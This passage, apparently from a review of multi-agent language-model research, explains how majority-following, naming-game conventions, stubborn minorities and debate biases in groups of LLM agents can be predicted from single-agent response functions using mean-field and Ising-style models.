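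*Semantic Fusion* (2026) considers agents that share a memory but each see only their own slice of it. The paper proves that what happens in a slice, seen from inside, has the same probabilities as the corresponding part of the whole system's behavior. Designers can therefore check a property of one slice on its own and know that it holds when the whole group runs. The result covers agents that choose their updates at random, including ones that use language models. However, checking one slice would not reveal the size of a majority, which usually depends on many slices.

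Other developers check agents while they run. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tests each message between negotiating agents against fixed requirements instead of proving claims about all possible states, because testing is faster. Such checks can stop a forbidden message, but they can't be used to predict how the group will behave.

A limit on the response function could provide a stronger guarantee. Suppose someone proved that each agent has at most a 1 percent chance of taking a harmful action per round, whatever it has seen. If the agents make their random choices independently within each round, a group of 1,000 will average at most ten harmful actions per round. The chance of 30 or more in a given round is below one in a million, regardless of how the agents are connected. A similar limit holds for any group size.

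An average of 1 percent over ordinary test prompts does not guarantee 1 percent whatever the agent has seen. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) offers a partial solution for a single model. Its method follows the model's possible outputs from a given prompt, drops the unlikely ones, and proves a limit on the resulting error. It then combines the results for many prompts into a statement about a population of prompts. In a group, however, the other agents write many of the prompts, so that population can change as they interact.

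## Language models that follow the majority or their neighbors

For simple choices, researchers can measure how a language-model agent responds to other agents and then calculate how a whole group is likely to behave. The calculation is easiest when every agent sees everyone else's opinion, because mean-field theory then leaves out very little.

### Fifty agents and two letters

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, simulated groups of agents that each held one of two meaningless opinions, labeled k and z. Each group started evenly split. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, were not shown their own current opinion, and were not told to agree.

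Models strongly prefer an option named "yes" to one named "no", whatever the other agents have chosen. Even the names "k" and "z" produced a slight preference, so the program swapped the two names at random between steps to cancel it.

The ten models came from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and dated from 2024 or earlier. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, within about ten updates per agent. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did, and Llama 3 70B did in some runs.

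The order parameter is again the majority margin *m*, which is positive when the first opinion leads. De Marzo and colleagues measured the probability *P* that an agent chooses the first opinion at each margin, and found that it approximately follows

*P*(*m*) = [tanh(*βm*) + 1]/2,

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. They call *β* the *majority force*. At *β* = 0 the agent flips a coin. When 60 percent of the others hold an opinion, the agent adopts it with probability 0.60 at *β* = 1 and 0.77 at *β* = 3.

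In the preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo did not follow this law. It showed no majority force and went slightly against small majorities. However, De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that every model followed the law. Prompt wording also affected some models' results. Two of five prompt wordings gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve that the formula did not fit, while GPT-4 Turbo's curve barely changed.

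### Two thresholds

Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, the Curie-Weiss model, in which every atom tends to point the way most others do. If the margin is *m*, an agent that updates will contribute 2*P*(*m*) − 1 = tanh(*βm*) to it on average. The margin therefore drifts toward tanh(*βm*) and comes to rest at a fixed point, where

*m* = tanh(*βm*).

A tie is always a fixed point. Near it, tanh(*βm*) is approximately *βm*, so a small lead grows if *β* is above 1 and shrinks if *β* is below 1. When *β* is above 1, there are also two stable fixed points, one for each opinion. At *β* = 1.5 they are at *m* = ±0.86, a split of 93 to 7. The transition is continuous, as in the polling model.

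Unanimity requires a stronger majority force, and how strong depends on the size of the group. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* agents has about *N*e^(−2*β*) dissenters on average. If that number is around one or lower, ordinary fluctuations soon bring it to zero. Setting it equal to one gives a second threshold,

*β* = (ln *N*)/2,

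which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

A group can therefore behave in three ways. Below *β* = 1, it stays near an even split. Between the two thresholds, it keeps a lasting majority but becomes unanimous only through a rare fluctuation, which takes an expected time that grows exponentially with *N*. At *β* = 1.5, for example, a group of 1,000 has about 70 dissenters and will practically never become unanimous. Above the second threshold, the group becomes unanimous in a time that grows only as the logarithm of *N*.

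The second threshold is a finite-size effect. The typical margin is already close to 1 there and rises smoothly through it. The simulations stopped as soon as the group was unanimous, so "consensus" means only that the group reached unanimity once. At *β* = 2, the formula gives each agent a 1.8 percent chance of leaving a unanimous group when it updates, so in a group of 50 about one agent would soon switch.

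### How large a group can agree

The majority force weakened as groups grew, so adding agents alone can take a group across a threshold. De Marzo and colleagues call the size at which this happens the *critical group size*. An early version of the preprint put it where *β* falls to 1, at about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o. A later version used the second threshold, (ln *N*)/2, which is harder to meet and rises as the group grows.

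The work appeared in Science Advances in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) gives the published critical sizes as about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and at least roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus at 1,000, the largest size tested.

AlphaGalileo's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, describes groups above the limit as splitting into two factions. But the formula predicts only about one dissenter on average in a group of 80 agents at the second threshold, where the majority force *β* is 2.2. For the group to really split, *β* would have to fall close to 1.

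More capable models tended to have a stronger majority force. Across the ten models, *β* at 50 agents had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding. Its correlation with the amount of text a model can read at once was weaker, at 0.49, and could have arisen by chance.

De Marzo and colleagues compare the critical sizes with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group. The comparison is loose because people in such groups know each other, while these agents only read a list of letters. De Marzo told Dolan that majority-following "is a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

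### Conforming or counting?

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether the majority force weakens in long lists because the models cannot tell which option is more common. They gave the same models sequences of k and z and asked for the more frequent letter. In the hard version, between 40 and 60 percent of the letters were k. With 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly 80 percent of the time, GPT-4o 76 percent and GPT-4 Turbo 75 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo could evidently find the majority but did not follow it. Accuracy also fell little, if at all, as the sequences got longer. The researchers concluded that the weakening came from the social nature of the prompt.

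Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, disagrees. He measured *β* for six models with the same prompt and argues that *β* reflects how well a model detects a weak majority in a long list. When he added the totals for each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling with group size. This is good evidence that the decline came from difficulty reading the list, because adding the totals removed the need to count and otherwise only made the prompt slightly longer.

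Itkin's control experiment complicates his explanation. When he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its accuracy did not fall with group size either, so the model could identify the majority in a long list when asked to. Together with the counting test, this suggests that GPT-4o can find a weak majority but often does not when asked for its opinion. If so, the limit depends on the prompt as much as on the model, and a designer could remove it by displaying a tally.

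Itkin also defines the critical size differently, as the size at which *β* falls to 1. In his terms a group has reached consensus if it has a lasting majority, while the published study requires unanimity. The two sets of figures are therefore not rival estimates of the same quantity:

| Model | Lasting majority lost (Itkin) | Unanimity becomes unlikely (De Marzo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | about 1,600 (version 3.3) | about 30 (version 3) |
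| GPT-4o | about 900 | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,600 | about 1,000 or more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not tested | above 1,000 |
| DeepSeek | no limit | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | no limit | not tested |

The two definitions give very different results for DeepSeek. Its majority force *β* stayed at about 1.9 in groups of every size, so by Itkin's definition it has no critical size. By the other definition, a constant *β* gives a limit of e^(2*β*), or about 45 agents for *β* = 1.9. Itkin does not claim that his absolute figures are accurate, because his method overestimates *β* in small groups.

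Another of his findings raises doubts about the formula itself. The models followed a 75 to 25 majority every time, however long the list. If *β* had fallen to 1, the formula would give a probability of only 0.73. A large group of agents that ignore a slight lead but always follow a large one could stay near a tie if it starts there, but become unanimous if it starts with a large majority. In such a group, *β* alone would not predict the outcome, and the change from one state to the other could be abrupt.

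### Replacing agents with fitted rules

Itkin measured the majority force as part of a broader method. A single run with a thousand language-model agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours. He instead queried a model a few hundred to a few thousand times, fitted a rule with 2 to 12 parameters to its answers, and simulated the group with that rule on a laptop. He fitted the rule only to individual decisions, so the group's behavior can be used to test it.

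His main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. In the original simulation, unemployment and inflation had a correlation of −0.62. A rule fitted to DeepSeek's answers gave −0.67 when the prompt asked the model to reason first, but related models gave −0.78 and −0.84. Without reasoning, the correlation was −0.43 or +0.04, depending on how the prompt described inflation. The method reproduced the sign of the correlation more reliably than its size.

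EconAgent also reproduced a well-known link between unemployment and output. Itkin found that the same link appears when households flip a coin to decide whether to work, because output in this economy depends almost entirely on how many people work. We therefore can't infer anything from the link about how the agents behave.

Itkin expects the method's accuracy to depend mainly on what each agent sees. If all agents see the same figure, such as the inflation rate, the error of a prediction based on averages shrinks as 1/√*N*. If each community sees its own figure, adding agents to the same communities stops helping, because everyone in a community shares an error. If agents see only their neighbors in a network, the error depends on who is connected to whom.

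To test these expectations, he wrote down predictions before running the simulations. All three predictions held for simulated epidemics on networks he had not used before. He then fitted rules to DeepSeek's decisions in EconAgent and gave the simulated households distorted versions of the same signal. All five predictions held for spending, but two failed for work.

Itkin traced both failures to the shape of the households' response to the signal. When nearly everyone already works, households that overestimate the signal can add few workers, while those that underestimate it can remove many, so their errors do not cancel. The average response therefore differs from the response to the average signal, however many agents there are. The difference he calculated, 0.018, matched the error in the simulation, although he found this explanation only after seeing the failures.

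In a repeat with 13 sets of answers from models made by five companies, the main predictions held for 12 sets. Outsiders can't confirm that the predictions came before the results, because Itkin added both to his public records at the same time.

### When the model prefers one answer

Meaningless letters remove a force that matters in most real decisions, the model's own preference. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put it back by using 100 pairs of opinions such as "globalism" and "nationalism", or "cats" and "dogs". Across nine newer models, the response function was usually close to

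*P*(*m*) = {tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}/2.

The bias *h* acts like an added margin, so a model with *h* = 0.2 responds to a tie as an unbiased model would to a 60–40 majority for the opinion the biased model prefers.

If *β* is above 1 and the bias is small, a majority against the model's preference can last. This metastable state disappears when *h* exceeds

*h*_c = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

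where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is 0.14 at *β* = 1.5 and 0.27 at *β* = 2. An agent with *β* = 2 and a bias just below 0.27 picks its preferred opinion about 74 percent of the time when the others are tied. A large group of such agents can nevertheless stay on the opposite side if it starts there.

To test the formula, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random opinion pairs for each model and started groups with 95 percent of agents holding the opinion the model was biased against. The calculated limit correctly predicted which pairs would keep that majority and which would lose it. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of all the pairs were in the range where such a majority can last.

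The researchers then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. Without them, groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly split settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". Adding 35 stubborn agents that favored "biological sex classification" switched the group to that opinion, and the group kept it after the stubborn agents left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

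When the experimenters gradually varied the number of stubborn agents, the majority held until a tipping point and then switched abruptly. It switched back at a different point, an effect called hysteresis. The tipping points calculated from *β* and *h* agreed well with the observed ones on average, though individual cases varied. For 50 agents with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, for example, the equations predict that it takes 15 stubborn agents to push the group away from its preferred opinion, but only 6 to bring it back.

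This is some of the best evidence that researchers can predict an abrupt change in a group from tests of single agents. But "misalignment" in the paper's title refers broadly to any group ending up opposed to the choice it would make from an even start, even if the choice is between tea and coffee. The experiments had no tasks, arguments or consequences.

### Four neighbors instead of the whole group

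De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed agents on a square grid where each saw only its four nearest neighbors. Each agent answered yes or no when asked which state it would like to have. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 Mini and Mistral 7B, all small models that anyone can download. The control parameter was the *sampling temperature*; raising it makes a model's choice of words more random.

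The natural comparison is the Ising model, in which atoms on a grid tend to align with their neighbors. It has a continuous transition that physicists can calculate exactly. To separate conformity from bias, De Nobili fitted the agents' answers to

ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = 2(*H* + *Jk*),

where *P* is the probability of answering yes and *k* is the number of neighbors saying yes minus the number saying no. *J* measures conformity, and *H* measures the built-in preference for one answer.

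Bias outweighed conformity in all three models. Llama conformed the most, with *J* about 0.35 and *H* about 2.8 at the lowest temperature. With these values, an agent whose four neighbors all say no still answers yes about 94 percent of the time. The agents in such a group agree because they are copies of one model and share its preference, so De Nobili warns that their unanimous vote is no better evidence than repeated answers from one copy.

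The transition did not match the Ising model, which has a true transition only when *H* is zero. De Nobili found that order faded gradually as the temperature rose. The susceptibility still peaked, and the peak's height grew as a power of the grid's width. The Ising model predicts an exponent of 1.75, and the measured exponents were 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi and 2.01 for Mistral.

Phi's perfect match was a coincidence. Its agents almost ignored their neighbors, with *J* close to zero, so they could not have formed the large aligned regions that produce this power in the Ising model. The peak appeared because Phi's bias vanished over a narrow range of temperatures. Someone who looked only at the group-level curve would have wrongly inferred that the agents were cooperating.

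Llama's conformity also shows where mean-field theory can fail on a grid. Without bias, replacing an agent's four neighbors with the group's average gives *β* = 4*J*, so the threshold is *J* = 0.25. The exact threshold for the Ising model is 0.44, because neighbors form local clusters that are lost in the average. At *J* = 0.35, mean-field theory would predict a lasting majority in a large group, but the exact solution predicts none.

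De Nobili used the labels "yes" and "no", which the letters k and z were meant to avoid, so the words themselves probably cause part of the large bias. He notes that changing the prompt can greatly alter the balance between bias and conformity. The grids were at most 35 agents wide, although the study needed about a billion model queries.

### Particles with a goal and a die

Noise destroys order in most of these models, but it can also help a group that is stuck. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, studied this with the language models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each agent had no memory or name and saw only its own state and those of its neighbors.

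Wang described the noise in words by telling the models that they were atoms in the Ising model at a given temperature. They should then have chosen the less likely state some of the time, but they always chose the more likely one, even when their written reasoning contained the right probability. He then gave them only a goal and a program they could use to pick one of their options at random. Each agent set the weights and could ignore the result.

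The task used a triangular grid on which each agent had six neighbors and took one of three roles. Every neighbor with the same role counted as a conflict, and the goal was to have none. An agent can get stuck when one neighbor shares its role, two have the second role and three have the third. It has one conflict if it stays, but would have two or three if it switched. If every agent in this position stays, the group may never reach its goal.

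Wang first tested single agents in this position. No model left without the die. Claude Opus 5.5 used the die to leave in 21 of 96 queries. It gave average weights of 0.74 to staying, 0.26 to the role with two conflicts and 0.003 to the role with three. DeepSeek left in 4 of 2,096 queries. GPT-6.2 Astra and Qwen never left.

He then simulated the grid with a simple rule based on measurements of how often an agent leaves such a position and how often it changes role without a conflict. In the simulation, Claude had a 0.94 chance of removing all conflicts within 40 rounds, compared with at most 0.08 for the other models.

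The real groups had 81 agents. Claude's group reached zero conflicts in round 22 from one random start and in round 34 from another. From the first start, the GPT-6.2 Astra and DeepSeek groups still had 17 conflicts each after 40 rounds, and the Qwen group had 22. Claude's agents used the die to leave stuck positions in 27 percent of cases, close to the 22 percent measured on single agents. They never rolled it when they had no conflict, so the random moves stopped once the group had no conflicts.

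These results agree with the prediction but are only weak evidence for the figure of 0.94. Two successes in two runs would happen 88 percent of the time if the true chance of success were 0.94, and 25 percent of the time if it were 0.5. The difference between the models is better supported, because it also appears in hundreds or thousands of single-agent queries.

### Twelve agents in three lanes

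Wang's second experiment had no such prediction to test. Twelve agents, six heading in each direction, moved along a circular track with three lanes. Each agent saw two cells ahead and two behind in every lane, and could move forward, move diagonally forward into a neighboring lane, or stay. The goal was to travel smoothly with few clashes. A natural order parameter is the number of lanes in which all traffic goes the same way.

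He tested two of the models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, from two starting arrangements, with and without the die. He ran each of the eight combinations once, for 100 rounds. In five of the runs, the traffic sorted itself into one-way lanes, after which every agent could move in every round. The direction of each lane varied from run to run, much as chance decides which opinion wins in the polling model.

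All four of Claude's runs ended in one-way lanes, with or without the die. GPT-6.2 Astra's lanes sorted in only one run, the one with the die and an evenly spaced start. This is probably because Claude's answers varied more. When a blocked agent faced an identical situation in the next round, Claude changed its answer about half the time, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so only about one time in twenty. Two agents that meet head-on and keep repeating the same moves can block each other indefinitely.

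The die reduced the average number of blocked GPT-6.2 Astra agents from about three to less than 1.5. Claude's lanes took longer to settle with the die, 76 rounds instead of 62 from the random start and 72 instead of 49 from the even start. Each combination was run only once, so those delays could be due to chance.

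## Language models settling on a shared word

A group can also reach agreement when no agent sees what most of the others are doing. In the *naming game*, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ. Each then sees the other's choice. When choosing a word, an agent has information only about its own recent meetings.

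In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran this game with groups of 24 language-model agents and a list of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent received a prompt listing its last five meetings and had to say what "Player 1" should choose next. The prompt didn't mention a group, so the agents had no reason to seek agreement with anyone but their current partner.

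Groups of agents nevertheless settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and with three of them this happened within about 15 rounds of pairings. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter. No agent directed this. After a match an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched to its partner's, so a letter that became more common than the others tended to spread further.

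### A preference that appears only with memory

If the letters are interchangeable, each should win equally often. To test this, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 first moves, which is consistent with no preference. Yet all 40 of its groups settled on M. The researchers call this kind of group preference *collective bias*. Groups of Llama 3 70B also settled on M every time, and groups of Llama 2 70B did in 36 of 40 runs. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, which is weaker evidence because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

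The bias comes from how an agent responds to its history. After a Llama 3.1 agent played M while its partner played Q, then played Q while its partner played M, it chose M next with probability 0.85. With the letters swapped, it chose Q with probability 0.45, whereas an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q with probability 0.85. Across the most likely histories, agents chose M 56 percent of the time by their third meeting. More agents then matched on M, which reinforced the preference.

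Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the results could equally reflect what the models had learned from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this objection overlooks the group's dynamics, including biases that agents lack at the start. Ashery and colleagues had also found collective bias with random six-character strings, which a model is unlikely to have seen before, though it could still recognize the game itself. For predicting a group's behavior, however, being able to measure the individual rule matters more than knowing where it came from.

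### Overturning a convention

As in the majority-following experiments, stubborn agents can overturn what a group has settled on. Ashery and colleagues started groups in which every agent remembered only matches on one letter, then introduced a *committed minority* that always played the other. Below a critical number of committed agents, the group settled into a mixed state. At that number, everyone else adopted the minority's letter. Ashery and colleagues list these numbers for each model:

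| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. Overturning M among Llama 2 agents took 16 committed agents, who were no longer a minority of the group. In similar experiments with people, the critical share of committed participants was about 25 percent.

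The figures for different models aren't fully comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five. For the other models, the switch also had to happen within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

### Reading the rule from output probabilities

Querying a model for every choice becomes too expensive in large groups. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) avoided this by measuring each model's entire response function in advance. They used Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, and allowed only two words per game.

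With two words, a meeting has four possible outcomes, because the agent and its partner each chose one of two. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can therefore be in

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

memory states. Flint and colleagues turned each state into a prompt. Before a language model produces a word, it calculates a score for every possible continuation. They read the scores *w*₁ and *w*₂ of the two allowed words and converted them into the probability of choosing the first:

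*q* = e^(*w*₁/*T*) / (e^(*w*₁/*T*) + e^(*w*₂/*T*)),

where *T* is the sampling temperature, set to 0.5. If the first word's score is higher by 1, for example, the agent chooses it 88 percent of the time. This gives the probability directly, without the sampling error of repeated queries. A simulated agent then only has to look up its current state in a table, which allowed simulations of up to a million agents, according to a university statement by Shamim Quadir.

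The 2025 preprint of the study compares the table with 1,000 actual answers from Phi-4 in each of 64 memory states. The answers differed significantly from the table in four states at the 5 percent level, about as many as chance would produce. Groups of live agents also ended up with nearly the same biases as simulated groups in the three cases tested.

### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

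Flint and colleagues tested 11 pairs of words with social meaning. They compared an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word on which groups of 24 agreed. The group's choice differed from the individual preference in three ways:

- **Amplified:** Llama and GPT-4o agents that leaned toward "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose "Mexican" even more often.
- **Created:** Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favored "African".
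- **Reversed:** Agents that initially preferred "straight" to "gay" formed groups that favored "gay".

Only amplification occurs in the standard mathematical version of the naming game, where an agent's bias doesn't depend on its history. The other two effects require agents whose preferences change with what they remember. These effects also vary by model. Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

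Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", which again does not mean a conflict with human values.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

For every model and word pair, one word won more often as the group grew. Flint and colleagues call it the *strong* word and the other the *weak* word. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 60 percent of runs with three agents, 72 percent with ten, 98 percent with 100 and practically all with 1,000.

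In a small group, the first few choices largely decide the outcome, because a word that gets ahead by chance soon fills most agents' memories and the group agrees on it within a few rounds. In a large group, early chance differences mostly cancel out. Agents keep meeting partners with different histories for longer, and their responses to those histories move the group toward the strong word.

The group size beyond which every run reached the same word ranged from two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". A rough calculation helps explain this range. If *N* agents choose between two words at random, the words' shares typically differ by about 1/√*N*, or 0.2 for 24 agents and 0.01 for 10,000. If the pull toward the strong word is 20 times weaker, the group must therefore be about 400 times as large for the pull to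 overcome chance. The crossover is a gradual finite-size effect, so the exact group size also depends on how many runs the researchers use to judge the outcome certain.

Group size can change which word a group is more likely to settle on. Llama groups reversed their members' preference for "straight" only when they had at least six agents. Smaller groups agreed before the agents' responses to their histories could outweigh their first choices.

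In the majority-following experiments, the majority force weakened as the agents read longer lists of opinions. In the shared-word experiments, an agent sees at most five meetings, so it follows the same individual rule in a group of six as in a group of 10,000, and the difference in outcome between the groups comes entirely from the agents' interaction.

### The equation for a group with memory

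To predict very large groups, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field theory that tracks the share *x*ₖ of agents in each memory state *k*:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. It follows from the table of responses. For example, if the two agents choose the first word with probabilities *q*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ, they match on it with probability *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ. Each then adds the match to its memory and, if the memory is full, drops its oldest meeting. The first term of the equation accounts for agents leaving state *k*, and the double sum accounts for those arriving.

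At a fixed point the two balance, so that

*x*ₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

for every state. Full agreement on either word is a fixed point if agents that remember five matches on it are certain to choose it again.

To test whether agreement is stable, suppose that nearly all agents are in the agreement state *n* and a tiny share *ε*ₖ is in each other state *k*. Dissenting agents then almost always meet agents in state *n*, and the equation becomes

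d*ε*ₖ/d*t* = −*ε*ₖ + Σᵢ *ε*ᵢ[*P*ₖ(*i*, *n*) + *P*ₖ(*n*, *i*)].

The two probabilities describe what happens to the memories of the dissenting agent and its partner. As with an infection, the outcome depends on whether each case leads to more or less than one new case on average. The largest eigenvalue of these equations gives the growth rate of the disturbance that lasts longest. Agreement is stable if this rate is negative and unstable if it is positive.

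In most cases, agreement on the strong word was stable, and in some of these, agreement on the other word was stable too. The preprint illustrates both situations with the words "White" and "African". Among Llama agents, the largest eigenvalue was 0.43 for agreement on "White" and −0.45 for agreement on "African", so even a tiny disturbance can eventually move a large group from "White" to "African". Among GPT-4o agents, both eigenvalues were negative, so a large group that already agrees on "White" will keep it after a small disturbance, although one that starts with empty memories ends up at "African".

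When both agreements are stable, the outcome depends on their *basins of attraction*, the sets of starting states that lead to each. Committed minorities influence the outcome by changing these basins. *Indirect tipping* (2026) calculated the basins for Phi agents facing a committed group. The basin for the committed group's word reached its maximum at the group's critical size.

The stability test also explains why some groups never agree. Large Llama groups stayed mixed when choosing between "less" and "more", because agreement on either word was unstable. They also stayed mixed between "old" and "young", where agreement on one word was unstable and agreement on the other was borderline, with a largest eigenvalue close to zero. For Qwen agents choosing between "husband" and "wife", agreement on the weak word was also borderline. A few runs with small Qwen groups failed to settle, but large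 groups reliably agreed on the strong word.

Flint and colleagues calculated such group outcomes from the responses of single agents in all 1,365 memory states, so Quadir's claim that no amount of testing single agents would reveal them is too strong. Testing only an agent's first choice would miss them.

### Biased consensus in debates

Developers often have several agents debate a question because this can improve their answers. Each agent first answers alone, then sees the others' answers and may revise its own. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, predicted when such a debate would turn a slight bias into near-unanimity. For two possible answers, the majority margin changes in each round according to

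*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh{[*λzm*(*t*) + *h*]/*T*} + noise.

Here *λ* measures how strongly an agent conforms, *z* is the number of other agents whose answers it sees, *h* is its own bias, and *T* is the sampling temperature. The noise term comes from the group's limited size.

The ratio *λz*/*T* acts as the majority force, so the threshold is again 1. Above it, a large group strongly amplifies even a weak bias. Suppose *λz* = 1 and *h* = 0.05. At *T* = 1.25, a lone agent picks its preferred answer 52 percent of the time, and 59 percent of a large group ends up choosing it. At *T* = 0.5, those figures rise to 55 percent and 98 percent.

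Okawa tested the formula on groups of 11 agents that chose between the symbols O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should do a task. She varied the temperature and added an artificial bias by raising the score of one answer. As predicted for such small groups, agreement rose smoothly as the temperature fell. The formula's predictions for the final round were mostly within the experimental uncertainty.

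This evidence would be stronger if Okawa had estimated *λ* and *h* from tests of single agents instead of from the debates themselves. Lowering the temperature also makes each agent choose its most likely answer more consistently, even without influence from others. The GPT models had a negative *λ*, so they tended to move away from the others' answers. Therefore, when groups of these models agreed at low temperatures, their shared bias was probably the cause.

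In a more demanding test, Okawa estimated the parameters from groups of three identical agents and used them to predict groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. The predictions closely matched the results. Across different levels of artificial bias, the final margin ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of identical agents but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. Mixing narrows the range because models with different biases and levels of conformity don't all respond to the same small lead.

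Okawa found similar patterns in two more realistic tasks. At temperatures below 0.5, ten agents recommending investments soon agreed on portfolios dominated by American assets, and six GPT-3.5 agents judging answers came to favor those written by GPT-3.5. Giving the investment agents slightly different temperatures reduced the measured bias from 0.918 to 0.898. That difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

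### Two words, identical agents and short memories

The complete table of responses is practical only because the game is so small. An agent that remembers five meetings has about ten billion possible memory states when it chooses among the ten letters of the original experiment, and one that remembers ten meetings has about 1.4 million even with only two words. In games this large, researchers would have to sample the states or find a simpler rule that approximates the model's responses.

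Flint and colleagues also studied only groups of identical agents that could all meet each other. Okawa's mixed debates suggest that combining different models could weaken a group's bias, but this may not hold in the naming game, where models sometimes favor opposite words. Two later studies drop the assumption that all agents can meet. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) puts agents that use Flint and colleagues' tables on networks and runs them for up to 100,000 rounds. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) compares eight networks and three memory lengths.

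The second study leaves out unlimited memory because it would let early meetings influence an agent permanently. Flint and colleagues obtained similar results with several fixed memory lengths. They also let agents add a short explanation to each choice, and larger groups again became more predictable, but they have not fully tested whether reversals occur in that version. Many deployed agents keep notes and files of no fixed length, which makes a complete table impossible for them.

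## Posts spreading through a network of language-model agents

In the naming game, any agent could meet any other, but on a social network, an agent sees only what its contacts do, and some agents have far more contacts than others. Baumann and Starnini predicted how posts spread through such networks by repeatedly querying a single agent. Their predictions were accurate only when they accounted for how many contacts each agent had.

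### A thousand agents and four posts

An *information cascade* is a chain of decisions in which each participant responds to what others have already done. Baumann and Starnini simulated cascades among 1,000 agents that could share one of four political posts: "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". Every agent used Mistral 7B at a temperature of 0.3. The prompt described the agent as a social media user trying to maximize engagement and stated that *m* of the *k* peers it followed supported the post. The agent then answered yes or no.

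At the start, a randomly chosen *seed* of agents shares the post. Each other agent decides whether to share it when one of its contacts does, and if it declines, it decides again when another contact shares. Agents can't undo sharing, so the cascade ends when no new agents share in a round. The order parameter is the fraction of agents that have shared the post by the end, and the control parameter is the size of the seed.

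Baumann and Starnini used three kinds of network:

- In the sparse network, random links give each agent two contacts on average.
- In the denser network, random links give each agent five contacts on average.
- In the hub network, agents join one at a time and link to three existing agents, usually well-connected ones. The average is about six contacts, but most agents have three to five and the largest hub has 155.

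For each post and network they ran 100 cascades at each of 12 seed sizes, or nine sizes in one case.

### How the number of contacts changes the response

The response function *f*(*m*, *k*) is the probability that an agent shares the post when *m* of its *k* contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini measured it for 147 values of *k* between 1 and 155, including every number of contacts that an agent had in their networks. They made 200 queries for each combination of *m* and *k*, or about two million queries per post.

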